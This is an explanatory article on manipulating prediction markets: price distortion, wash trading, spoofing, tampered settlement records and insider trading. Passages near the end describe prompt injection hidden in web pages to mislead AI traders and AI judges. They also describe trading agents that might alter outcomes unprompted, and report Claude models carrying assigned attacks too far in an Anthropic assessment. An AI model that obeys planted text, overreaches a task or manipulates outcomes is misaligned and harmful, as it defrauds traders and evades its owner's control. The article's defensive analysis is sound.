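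The real markets fit this explanation fairly well. When a question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, traders could compare the price with another estimate. They undid 47% of the manipulation in these markets within a week, and 23% in the others. But fewer than a tenth of the markets had a Metaculus counterpart, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Markets with at least the median number of traders also recovered faster, with 33% of the manipulation undone within a week, compared with 17% in the rest.

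These results are strong evidence about small markets but weak evidence about large ones. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 mana, so no bet cost more than about $2. Hanson and Oprea's informed traders could expect to gain less than that by correcting the price, so they had almost no incentive to trade. The average market had only about 25 mana (25 cents) of trading in the previous day. The shocks were also small enough to look plausible. In an earlier experiment, Colin Camerer placed racetrack bets and cancelled them before the race, and their effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

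A follow-up experiment partly tested whether real money would help. Manifold briefly ran markets in a currency that users could redeem for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices in 110 of them by 4 points, at an average cost of about $16. The resulting error shrank substantially over six days but did not disappear. In markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, traders corrected 43% of the error, compared with 51% in similar mana markets. With only 110 markets, that difference means little, but there is no sign that real money solved the problem.

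Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a real manipulator could do better than they did by betting repeatedly and varying the amounts. They also suggest that a false price could last longer in a very large market, because reversing it would cost more and traders would assume that an expensive trade reflects better information. This is possible, but in their own data prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, and they did not test a market that large.

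### How much money a manipulator needs

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) studied larger distortions with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many programmed traders follow simple rules. A hundred ordinary traders received noisy but mostly accurate signals about an election and bet accordingly. One "whale", a trader with far more money than the others, always valued the contract about 10 points too high. In the simulation, the whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error.

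Their mathematics gives a simple rule for where the price settles. If the whale holds a share s of the money, then

price = (1 − s) × true chance + s × whale's valuation

A whale with 40% of the money and a valuation 10 points too high causes a price error of 4 points. The formula has no threshold, so a whale with 10% of the money causes an error of 1 point. A manipulator can also bet on a valuation they don't believe. By the same formula, someone with 10% of the money who bets as if a 50% event were certain moves the price to 55%, though they must stake everything to do so. The 40% figure, which describes one simulated whale, is therefore a poor guide to how much of the money a determined manipulator would need.

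The relevant total is also the money in one market, not on the whole exchange. Forty percent of the money behind a presidential election contract might be tens of millions of dollars, but on an obscure question it might be a few hundred. Older venues capped how much each person could hold, and PredictIt's cap was $3,500 per market as of 2025. Smart and colleagues contrast this with Kalshi's 2024 announcement that individuals could trade up to $7 million per contract, and eligible companies up to $100 million.

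The simulation supports part of Hanson and Oprea's argument, because well-informed traders earned more when a whale was present. It also supports Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation of why errors last. Recovery hardly changed when the simulated traders gave a little weight to the market price, but when they relied on it entirely, errors faded more slowly and the price began to swing back and forth. However, Smart and colleagues gave every trader a new, independent signal of the truth at each step, while real traders on a neglected question may receive no new information for weeks.

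In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket, and Smart and colleagues say the bet temporarily raised Trump's odds. It is a documented case of one person moving a major market, but not of manipulation, which depends on the trader's intent. Trump won, and the trader may simply have thought the contract was underpriced.

### Wash trading and spoofing

A manipulator can also fake trading activity. Wash trades between linked accounts change nobody's overall position and add no information, but they increase recorded volume, which people often take as a sign that many traders support a price. Polymarket's home page ranked markets by 24-hour volume, so wash trades could draw attention to a chosen contract.

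The Columbia University estimate that Fortune reported in November 2025 comes from *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* by Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, revised in January 2026. They scored each Polymarket wallet on how consistently it closed the positions it opened. Ordinary traders and market makers also do this, so the researchers repeatedly adjusted each wallet's score toward the scores of the wallets it traded with. A wallet finished with a high score only if it consistently closed its positions and traded mainly with others that did the same.

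By this method, nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume up to October 2025 looked like wash trading, and 14% of the 1.26 million wallets appeared to engage in it. The weekly share reached nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. Sports markets had the highest share over the whole period, but the estimate for election markets reached 95% in one week of March 2025. The researchers stress that these figures are estimates, and there is no list of proven wash trades to check them against.

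Wash traders were most likely trying to earn a new digital token that users expected Polymarket to give to active traders, rather than to move prices. At the time, Polymarket charged no fees and did not check identities. The global platform now charges takers in most categories, so wash trading costs more than it did. Dubach counted only the wash trades that could be detected directly and found a median of 1% of volume per market in early 2026, with a maximum of 22%. Because this much stricter test gives only a lower bound, it does not show how far wash trading has declined.

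A spoofer places orders they intend to cancel before anyone fills them. Suppose the bid is $0.49, the ask is $0.51, and a trader wants to sell 1,000 Yes contracts for more than the current bid. They post bids for 20,000 contracts at $0.47 and $0.48. Other traders' bots treat this as strong demand and raise their own bids to $0.52. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the 20,000. The false bids cost nothing if the spoofer cancels them in time, but a large seller who arrives first can fill them and leave the spoofer with unwanted contracts. US law bans both wash trading and spoofing.

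Spoofing is harder for outsiders to study. Polymarket records completed trades on a public blockchain but matches orders elsewhere, so a cancelled bid leaves no trace on the blockchain. Its live data feed shows the total size of the bids at each price, so somebody who saves the feed can see a large bid disappear, but not who posted it. Dubach also found that guesses from the feed about whether a buyer or a seller had started a trade were right only about 59% of the time. A bot that judges demand from the feed alone therefore has poor evidence, even without manipulation.

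### What AI adds

Operating many accounts is already cheap without AI, because ordinary scripts can do it. Sirolly and colleagues found clusters of wallets, some numbering in the tens of thousands, that traded almost entirely among themselves. An AI system might make such accounts harder to recognise by giving each one a different trading style and different comments, though this is conjecture. This would help only to a limited extent, because the detection method looks for groups that trade mainly with each other. To avoid detection, the accounts would have to trade more with outsiders, who are often better informed, and the wash-trading clusters typically lost money overall. On Kalshi, identity checks also make it harder to operate many accounts.

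False news could be a cheaper way to move a price than buying contracts. In a hypothetical case, someone buys Yes at $0.10 on whether a minister will resign by Friday. They then publish a forged resignation letter, have a few dozen accounts discuss it, and sell at $0.30 before the minister's office denies it. Other people's money moves the price, and traders have to believe the story for only a few minutes. AI makes it easier to produce the letter, the discussion and a fake photograph when the manipulator needs them. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest a mild version of this, which they call "manipulation through buzz", as a question for future research. Their own experiment used only trades, so its 60-day effect does not measure what false stories can do.

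A manipulator could also target AI traders that search the web by publishing a page with a false poll or an invented weather reading. The page could also contain text, invisible to human visitors, that instructs the model to treat a contract as certain to pay. This technique, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and web pages as the same kind of input and doesn't always keep them apart. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested did search the open web before trading real money, but the experiment doesn't show that anybody planted text for them.

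Zhang and colleagues limited their models to 15% of the account in any one market, allowed them only approved tools, and gave them no way to withdraw money. These limits protect the account's owner more than the market price. A model that trades on a false page can still buy $1,500 of the wrong contract from a $10,000 account, and a thousand such accounts could put $1.5 million into the same market.

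A thousand accounts are more likely to all believe the page if they are similar. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can produce good prices even when individual traders are foolish, as long as their mistakes are independent. AI traders that run on the same model, or on models trained on similar data, may make the same mistake at the same time. Hanson and Oprea's defence does not cover this case well, because their informed traders know something that the manipulator cannot change, while traders who all rely on the same search results may be getting their information from the manipulator.

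### Whether AI traders would correct false prices

AI traders could also make it faster and cheaper to correct a manipulated price. Automated traders already close many price gaps on Polymarket within seconds. More importantly, AI lowers the cost of research. Few people would spend an hour on a question to earn $9, but an AI trader might research it if doing so cost a few cents, and it can watch thousands of neglected markets at once. This would bring the informed traders that Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on to markets that now lack them.

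The existing evidence is less encouraging. The gaps that bots close quickly are mostly arithmetical, such as prices that should add up to $1 and don't. A manipulator who moves one isolated contract, and lets its No price fall as its Yes price rises, creates no such gap. On Manifold, bots did a large share of the trading and many of them looked for mispriced markets, yet most of Rasooly and Rozzi's distortion was still there after a month. Those bots were from early 2024 and there was very little money to be made, so a better-funded market with current AI models might recover much faster. But the models in Prediction Arena were newer, and they should have done better on Kalshi if they could reliably tell a false price from a true one.

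Even a model that recognises a false price needs money to correct it. Raven-Agent's betting formula would stake at most about 7% of an account on No when Yes is priced at $0.70 and its true chance is 50%. Reversing the whole move in the earlier example takes $336, so a single trader following that formula would need an account of at least $4,700. Many small AI traders could reverse the move together, provided they did not all read the same false story.

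AI traders should therefore be best at correcting a manipulated price when they can check it against something the manipulator does not control, such as an official data release or a forecast on another site. They should be worst at it on questions about rumours, private decisions and unpublished results, where a few web pages may be the only evidence and a faster AI trader may just be the first to buy at the false price.

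## Changing the event or the record that settles the bet

Outcome manipulation is changing an event, or the record of it, in order to win a bet. A trader could bribe a goalkeeper to change the result of a match, or alter only the published score. Either can work because the record decides who gets paid. A trader who pushes up a price has to sell before it falls back, but one who manipulates the outcome can wait for the contract to settle in their favour.

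### When interference pays

Suppose a trader holds N Yes contracts and can raise the chance of a Yes settlement by d. Each contract pays $1, so the expected payout rises by N × d. Interfering is profitable on average if

N × d > cost of interfering + expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the punishment.

For example, 50,000 contracts at $0.20 cost $10,000. If the true chance is 20%, they pay $10,000 on average and the trader breaks even, ignoring fees. Raising the chance to 60% increases the average payout by $20,000, to $30,000. If the interference costs $5,000 and carries a 10% chance of a $100,000 fine, the trader still makes $5,000 on average, but has a 40% chance of losing the bet. With half as many contracts, the average payout rises by only $10,000 and the scheme loses money on average.

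Limits on holdings therefore help. Under PredictIt's cap of $3,500 per market, a trader could buy 17,500 contracts at $0.20, and the same interference would be worth $7,000. Kalshi's 2024 limit for individuals, $7 million per contract, would allow 35 million contracts and a gain of $14 million, if that many were for sale at that price. A limit works only if the exchange knows which accounts belong to the same person, which is much harder to determine when traders use pseudonymous wallets.

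Liquidity usually restricts N long before a limit of that size does. With the automated market maker from the earlier example and b at 1,000, a manipulator who can raise the chance from 20% to 60% would buy until the price reaches $0.60. This takes about 1,792 contracts and costs $693. The contracts pay out $1,075 on average, for a profit of $382. Every further contract would cost more than the $0.60 it is worth, so $382 is the most this trader can expect to make, however rich they are. So although the price in a neglected market is easy to distort, fixing the outcome is unlikely to be profitable there unless it costs almost nothing.

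The condition does not include the price the trader paid. A trader who bought honestly and now expects to lose has as much reason to interfere as one who planned to from the start.

### Theory

Ottaviani and Sørensen published what they believed was the first formal analysis of the problem. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, consider employees who bet on whether their firm will finish a project on time. Each employee can help or hinder the project, at a cost that rises ever more steeply with effort. Their solution simplifies to a short rule. Each trader increases their effort until

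cost of a little more effort = (π − p) / A

where π is the trader's own estimate of the chance of success, p is the price and A measures how much the trader dislikes risk. Those who think the price is too low buy Yes and help the project. Those who think it is too high buy No and hinder it. A larger disagreement with the price leads to a larger bet and more effort.

The two sides' efforts partly cancel out. Suppose two equally cautious traders put the chance of success at 40% and 10%. In the model, the price is then about 21%, which is 19 points below the optimist's estimate and 11 points above the pessimist's. If the cost of extra effort rises in proportion to the effort already made, the pessimist undoes about three fifths of the optimist's work. The project becomes somewhat more likely to succeed, but most of the effort on both sides is wasted. With two such traders, the net push is always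 toward 50%, because a given effort changes a probability most when that probability is near 50%.

The price in this model remains a sensible forecast because all the traders know that the others are interfering and allow for it. An accurate price therefore doesn't prove that the market is harmless. But assuming that traders know about the interference is a strong assumption, since those on a public exchange rarely know who can affect the outcome. The model also treats helping and hindering a project as equally hard, and in most projects sabotage is easier.

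Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied whether a sponsor can pay for forecasts without letting anyone gain from doing harm. Suppose a firm pays an employee $1 minus the squared error of their forecast that a product will ship on time. An employee who said 30% receives $0.51 if it ships on time and $0.91 if it is late, and so would profit from sabotage. The firm can remove this incentive by adding $1 to the payment whenever the product ships on time. The employee then receives $1.51 if it ships on time and $0.91 if it is late. Honest forecasting still pays best, because the bonus does not depend on the forecast.

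Such safeguards are expensive. Shi and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the cost of any such safeguard relative to an ordinary scheme grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. An exchange cannot use them in its ordinary contracts, because every Yes contract has a matching No, and whoever holds the No gains if the event doesn't happen.

A forecaster can also influence an event by publishing a forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines the incentives this creates. Suppose that a published forecast of 30% would be exactly right, but that each point the forecast moves shifts the chance of the event by a quarter of a point in the same direction. Announcing 20% instead lowers the true chance to 27.5% and improves the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.210 to 0.205 (lower is better).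 The score improves because the event becomes easier to predict, which more than offsets the forecast's loss of accuracy.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that situations like this exist for every scoring rule that would normally reward honesty, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never the honest one. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that keep the error as small as they like, but these rules penalize an error near some probabilities far more than the same error near others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

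Markets do better in their analysis. If each trader has little weight, the price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that remains correct after everyone has seen it. (One person trading through many accounts would not count as small.) Such a forecast can still do damage. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be self-consistent. Under their formula, a forecast of 75% produces a 77% chance of a run, while a forecast of 30% produces a chance of about 25%. A forecaster who started a little above 60% and kept updating would end up at 90%, which would be accurate partly because the earlier forecasts had made a run more likely.

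Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* offers a partial remedy when forecasters advise a decision-maker. If they compete for a fixed total reward, none of them gains by steering the decision toward whatever is easiest to predict. This does not help with a trader who wants a particular outcome, such as one who holds 50,000 Yes contracts.

### Four cases involving people

On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Users of Kalshi and Polymarket had bet $84,000 on which words would come up during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Armstrong changed the event itself, and the record of the call was accurate. Roberts (2025), in *Coinbase's latest run places Brian Armstrong among the great leaders*,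 describes how some people worried about the ethics and others found it funny.

The sum was small, but it took little effort. When a person can decide the outcome with one sentence, the cost in the condition above is close to zero, and only the penalty can deter them. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026) notes that the CFTC regards contracts on events within the control of one or a few people as especially open to manipulation. The release date of an AI model would also fit that description.

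Two weeks later, somebody edited an online map that was used to settle a bet on Polymarket. Users had put $1.3 million into a market on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by November 15. The market relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. The edit showed a Russian advance that had not taken place. The market paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* put the possible profit at up to 33,000%. That implies a price of about a third of a cent per contract, so $30 would buy nearly 10,000 contracts.

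In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War confirmed that the edit was unauthorized and apologized, without mentioning betting. It dated the edit to the night of November 15 to 16, US Eastern time. But 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed the advance just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, early morning in Washington and at least half a day sooner. On November 18 the institute removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him, but the institute did not confirm this. The edit was certainly false, but its motive is inferred from its timing.

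Under the contract's wording, a brief error on the map was enough to settle the bet. The website Struct reproduces the rules of a sister contract with a deadline of November 21. That contract would settle as Yes if the map showed any part of a particular road intersection in red by the deadline, even if the intersection was later lost. Such a rule makes sense for a real battle, in which a town can change hands twice.

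The institute has since started to label its map as unfinished while staff are editing it, which gives an exchange a clear reason to wait before settling bets. It also told 404 Media that it objects to the use of its maps for betting and does not consent to it. Such bets create a new security problem for an organisation that did not choose to take it on and earns nothing from them.

Daily temperature contracts can have the same weakness, because a single high reading sets the day's maximum. Polymarket used a weather station at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport to settle its contracts on the city's daily high. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that readings there jumped by 4C on the evening of April 6, 2026. On the evening of April 15, the temperature had fallen from a peak of 18.8C to 16.9C, then rose to 21.9C in 12 minutes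 while the humidity plunged. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18C would not be that day's highest reading. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million, and each drew more than double the usual volume.

Météo-France, the national weather agency, filed a police complaint over tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that the complaint was based on physical findings on one of its instruments as well as the data. This evidence makes tampering much more likely than a freak gust of warm air, although a complaint does not prove who did it or why. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that a French weather association suspects a betting scam. If so, someone altered the temperature record without changing the actual weather in Paris.

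The possible harm extended beyond the losing bettors, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the same station for takeoffs and landings. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, told Insurance Journal that errors in the station's data can be dangerous. A trader weighing N × d against their own costs has no reason to consider that risk.

Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport on April 19, but they still depend on one station. A contract on the day's average temperature would be far harder to manipulate, since a 5C error that lasts 12 minutes changes a 24-hour average by only about 0.04C. Using the median of several stations would also help, because a cheat would have to tamper with more than one.

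In the fourth case, bettors threatened a journalist to try to get him to change the record. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent at the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh, outside Jerusalem. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the rules, an intercepted missile did not count, even if it landed in Israel and caused damage, so people who had bet on No wanted Fabian to write that the explosion came from falling fragments.

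Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes how the pressure on him grew. It began with polite emails asking for a correction. Someone then circulated a forged reply in which Fabian seemed to agree that the missile had been intercepted. Another journalist was offered a share of the winnings by an acquaintance for persuading Fabian. Finally, a man calling himself Haim threatened Fabian and his family and claimed to stand to lose $900,000. If the No contracts would pay that amount, each percentage point added to the probability of No was worth $9,000 to their owner. Washington Post reporters reviewed one of the threatening messages for an article carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

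Fabian did not change the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities. The attempt failed because Fabian had good evidence, including footage of a large explosion, and was willing to withstand the threats. He worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings, and such a deal would be much harder to discover than a threat.

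All four cases came to light because observers noticed something odd. A smaller temperature spike or a more plausible advance on the map might have passed unnoticed, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to how common the practice is.

### Who decides the outcome

Kalshi itself decides which side of a bet to pay, though traders can complain. The CFTC regulates the company.

Polymarket uses a system called UMA to decide how bets settle. UMA works on the assumption that most people will tell the truth. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, which is money they risk losing if they are wrong. The proposal stands unless someone objects within a fixed period. If someone does, the question can go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital token, where those with more tokens get more votes.

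Settling bets through UMA is cheap and quick when the answer is obvious. It also gives traders another way to manipulate the result, because a trader who owns UMA tokens can vote on their own bet. Even if the event and the published record are both clear, N × d will be positive if the trader's votes could sway the result. Voting does not use up the tokens, so the main cost to a trader who already owns them may be the loss in their value if people stop trusting the system. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) warn in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that a small group could influence outcomes if voting power is concentrated or few people take part.

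Many disputes involve no cheating. One Polymarket contract asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Nobody had altered the event or the photographs, but traders disagreed about whether the outfit was a suit, since the pieces did not match and he wore no tie. More than $200 million had been traded on the question. People proposed and disputed both answers, and UMA token holders settled on No. Angry traders complained that a few large holders controlled the vote, while UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied that anybody had manipulated it.

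### AI models as judges

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models could replace the token holders. They found 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket up to October 2025, or about 0.4%. Trading in disputed markets came to about $972 million, and the market on Zelensky's clothes would account for more than a fifth of that.

They then gave five models with web access the 259 disputed markets that had reached a final result. They told the models to apply Polymarket's rules and use only information available before UMA's decision. Each model judged every case three times, and the majority answer counted.

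| Model (developer) | Agreed with UMA's result | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max (Alibaba) | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview (OpenAI) | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The best model disagreed with UMA in 27 of the 259 cases. These figures don't show how many of the 27 the model got wrong, because the test measures agreement with UMA rather than with the truth. If token holders had voted dishonestly in some of those markets, a perfect judge would have scored below 100%.

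The scores may also overstate the models' ability. An instruction to ignore later information is a weak safeguard when a search engine can return a page that reports the final result, and a model may have read about the case in training. Wen and colleagues compare the scores with chance, but a judge that always chose the more common answer might also beat chance comfortably. They describe a disputed market as typically going through a proposed outcome, a dispute, a new proposal and then settlement. Some of the 259 may therefore have ended with a second proposal that nobody challenged, which would make them easier than cases that went to a vote.

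The models were much worse at predicting disputes. The best model was 57% accurate when given only the rules and dates of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes. Two of the four models did worse than chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from confused or changing facts rather than from the wording of the rules. That may be right for the sample as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with the suit.

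All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably weigh evidence better. An AI judge would also have the advantage of having no stake in the bet, unlike a token holder who trades. But better reasoning does not remove the danger of false evidence. A judge that searches the web could find a forged email like the one attributed to Fabian, or a page with hidden instructions. If the exchange announces which model it will use, a cheat can privately test draft pages on the same model until one produces the desired answer, which is harder to do with token holders. An exchange could reduce the problem by restricting the judge to an approved list of sources, but cheats would then target those sources, as they did in Myrnohrad and Paris.

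### What an AI trader with web access could do

The AI traders in Prediction Arena could read the web but not send emails or edit web pages. Many general-purpose AI agents can send emails and edit pages, and an owner could connect one to a trading account.

Such an agent could post rumours, ask newsrooms for corrections, file reports with public agencies, or edit a page that anyone can change. Each of these might alter a record that settles a contract. Some would alter the event itself if the contract depends on, for example, how many people sign a petition or how often a phrase appears on a social network. Tampering with a thermometer is harder for software, though an agent with money could try to hire someone to do it.

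If the owner orders the interference, AI mainly makes it cheaper. In the small market described earlier, raising the chance from 20% to 60% was worth at most $382, and few people would spend days on that. An agent that could do it for $10 of computing would make up to $372 each time, and it could search thousands of contracts for those with the weakest settlement sources. Low liquidity now protects obscure markets by keeping the prize small, but that protection weakens as the cost of trying falls. The expected penalty would rise with the number of attempts, however, and a hundred strange settlements won by related accounts would be easier to notice than one.

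Persuasion also has limits. Fabian became suspicious partly because two strangers had asked about the same trivial detail within a day. An AI agent could write in different styles and invent better reasons for asking, but it could not change the footage of the explosion. Careful reporters with direct evidence should be fairly safe from such emails, however many arrive, but a volunteer who maintains a web page in their spare time may simply accept a correction that looks plausible.

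An agent might also interfere without being told to. If its only instruction is to increase an account's balance, it could do so by forecasting better or by changing the outcome, and the instruction does not distinguish between the two. Whether a model would change the outcome depends on its training and on what else it has been told.

An Anthropic assessment of cybersecurity incidents suggests how an agent can go too far, though none of the incidents involved a bet. The Claude models kept working on their assigned exercises, although in some cases they tried to stop. They did not hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. When researchers changed one transcript to give stronger signs that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 recognised that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway. The models went wrong by pursuing an assigned task too far, which is also the most plausible way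 for a trading agent to go wrong. But the exercises told the models to carry out a cyberattack, which encourages such behaviour much more than an instruction to trade profitably does. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

The simplest precaution is to let a trading agent read the web but not write to it. Ordinary code can enforce this by fetching pages for the agent and blocking form submissions, messages and account logins. An honest owner loses very little, since an agent doesn't need an email account to forecast a temperature. The precaution won't stop an owner who wants to change the outcome and gives the agent the tools to do it.

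## Trading on private information, and revealing it

A trader who already knows how an event will turn out can profit without interfering with it. An employee may have seen the company's unpublished figures, and a soldier may know the date of a raid. Their trades make the price more accurate, which is what people want from a prediction market, but the information usually belongs to someone else. Inside information is non-public information that matters to a contract's value and that the trader has a duty not to use. Much private information falls outside that definition. For example, someone who pays for their own opinion poll has no such duty and can trade on the result.

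### What insiders do to prices

A model that the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985 captures both the benefit and the harm. Take an event with a 50% chance, and let α be the share of traders who know the outcome. The rest buy or sell Yes at random. Market makers cannot tell the two groups apart, so to break even they must set their prices at

ask = (1 + α) / 2 and bid = (1 − α) / 2

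With no insiders, the bid and ask are both $0.50. If 10% of traders are insiders, the bid is $0.45 and the ask is $0.55. Uninformed traders then lose an average of 5 cents per contract. Market makers break even, so this money goes to the insiders.

In return, the price becomes informative. Each purchase of Yes multiplies the odds of Yes by (1 + α)/(1 − α), or about 1.22 here, and each sale divides them by the same amount. If the true outcome is Yes, the price takes about 110 trades on average to reach 90%. Doubling the insiders' share to 20% cuts that to about 30 trades but doubles the spread to 20 cents.

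The model overstates how much the public learns from insider trading because it assumes that everyone trades the same amount. A real insider wants to buy as much as possible before the price moves, and so has good reason to trade slowly and look like everyone else. The public learns less from the price when insiders hide their trading well.

### Whether to tolerate it

In *Insider Trading and the Stock Market* (1966), the legal scholar Henry Manne made the classic case for tolerating insider trading, arguing that insiders' trades move share prices toward their correct level sooner. The argument is arguably stronger for event contracts, since their main benefit to the public is a forecast. Trading is also sometimes the only safe way for the best-informed people to reveal what they know, such as when an engineer knows that a project will be late but managers insist that it is on schedule. Some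 firms have run internal prediction markets, of the kind that Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed, to gather such knowledge.

A firm that runs an internal market has agreed to let its staff bet on its business, but an employee who bets on a public exchange without permission takes information that the firm wanted to keep private. Other traders pay for this through a wider spread. Insiders may also drive away people who do honest research. A forecaster who spends a week on a question and then loses to somebody who already knew the answer will probably stop trading such questions. The accuracy of the price then depends on whether an insider trades. An insider who can influence the timing of an announcement may also delay it until they have finished buying.

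The benefit of an earlier answer depends on what people can do with it. People who have to plan around a bridge are helped by learning in March that it will not open in June. But learning in November which celebrity will top a December list helps almost nobody except other bettors, and early warning of a military raid could be most useful to its targets. A rule based on whether the information's owner gave permission therefore seems better than one based on accuracy, although it would also silence an engineer whose managers are hiding a delay.

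### The Google engineer

On May 27, 2026, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the office alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million. The CFTC filed a civil case against him the same day.

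The bets concerned Year in Search, Google's annual list of the most-searched people and topics. Prosecutors say Spagnuolo looked up the unpublished results in an internal tool with a red "Google Confidential" banner. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* sets out the alleged sequence. He opened the data on about October 15, 2025, and began betting the next day through an account called AlphaRaccoon. On November 27 he looked again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person. About three hours later he bet on d4vd at a price close to zero. Google published the list on December 4.

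He had earlier bet on Lamar, according to Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026). His inside information in October was therefore a provisional count that later changed, and the Lamar bet would have misled anyone who copied it.

Not all the bets were long shots. *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes the complaint as listing about $937,688 bet on No for Bianca Censori as the most-searched person, at an average implied probability of about 85%. That must be the price of No, because at $0.15 a contract this one bet would have made about $5.3 million, several times the alleged total. At $0.85, it would have made roughly $165,000. Most traders already expected Censori not to win, so the bet could do little to correct the market price and mainly took money from the people on the other side.

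Other users suspected AlphaRaccoon before the government did, and speculated on Discord and X that the account's owner worked at Google. Morrison Foerster notes that, according to the CFTC, their suspicions informed the investigation. Spagnuolo allegedly deleted the username and passed the money through services that hide its origin. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the FBI later traced the account's cryptocurrency payments.

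Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges on September 2. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), citing Wired, reports that they do not flatly deny that he profited from internal information. They argue that the bets were not swaps, the type of derivative the commodities charge depends on, and that US law does not apply to a foreigner betting on a foreign platform. They also argue that the data had no commercial value to Google.

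The argument about commercial value matters because of a 2025 appeals court ruling. The court threw out the fraud conviction of a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had traded on unpublished plans for its home page. Sidley explains that under this ruling, confidential business information counts as property for wire fraud only if it has economic value to the business. Prosecutors therefore describe Year in Search as a source of advertising revenue that depends on secrecy. Google's comments could help either side. It called the bets a serious breach of its policies, but it also told Axios, in *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case*, that the data was marketing material in a tool open to all employees.

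In early December 2026, a soldier became the first person to face trial for insider trading on a prediction market. Spagnuolo had not stood trial by then.

### Bets on military operations

The soldier is Gannon Van Dyke, a special forces master sergeant whom prosecutors charged in April 2026. They say he helped plan and carry out the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and used classified information to bet on it. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) gives the figures in the indictment: 13 trades between December 27 and January 2, a stake of $33,934 and a profit of about $409,881. If every contract paid out, he bought them for less than 8 cents each on average. Other traders still thought Maduro's removal very unlikely while Van Dyke, who allegedly knew the plan, was buying, so his trades did little to make the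 forecast more accurate.

Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on December 7. His lawyers intend to argue that people did not widely regard such bets by military personnel as illegal or improper. They also asked the court to dismiss the case because the contracts were not swaps, but the court refused and left that question for the trial, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*. The outcome will bear on Spagnuolo's case but may not settle it. Sidley points out that Maduro's fall could affect world oil prices, while a list of popular searches mostly affects Google. Van Dyke cannot contest the CFTC's civil case against him until the criminal case is over, according to Law360's *Soldier Must Wait To Argue CFTC Case Over Maduro Trades*.

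There may be many more such bets. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group. The group searched Polymarket for wallets that bet at least $2,500 at odds of 35% or less, typically from a new account that soon cashed out and vanished. It found 566, of which 152 had bet on military markets. Those 152 won 97.2% of their military bets on average and made $8 million in all on those markets.

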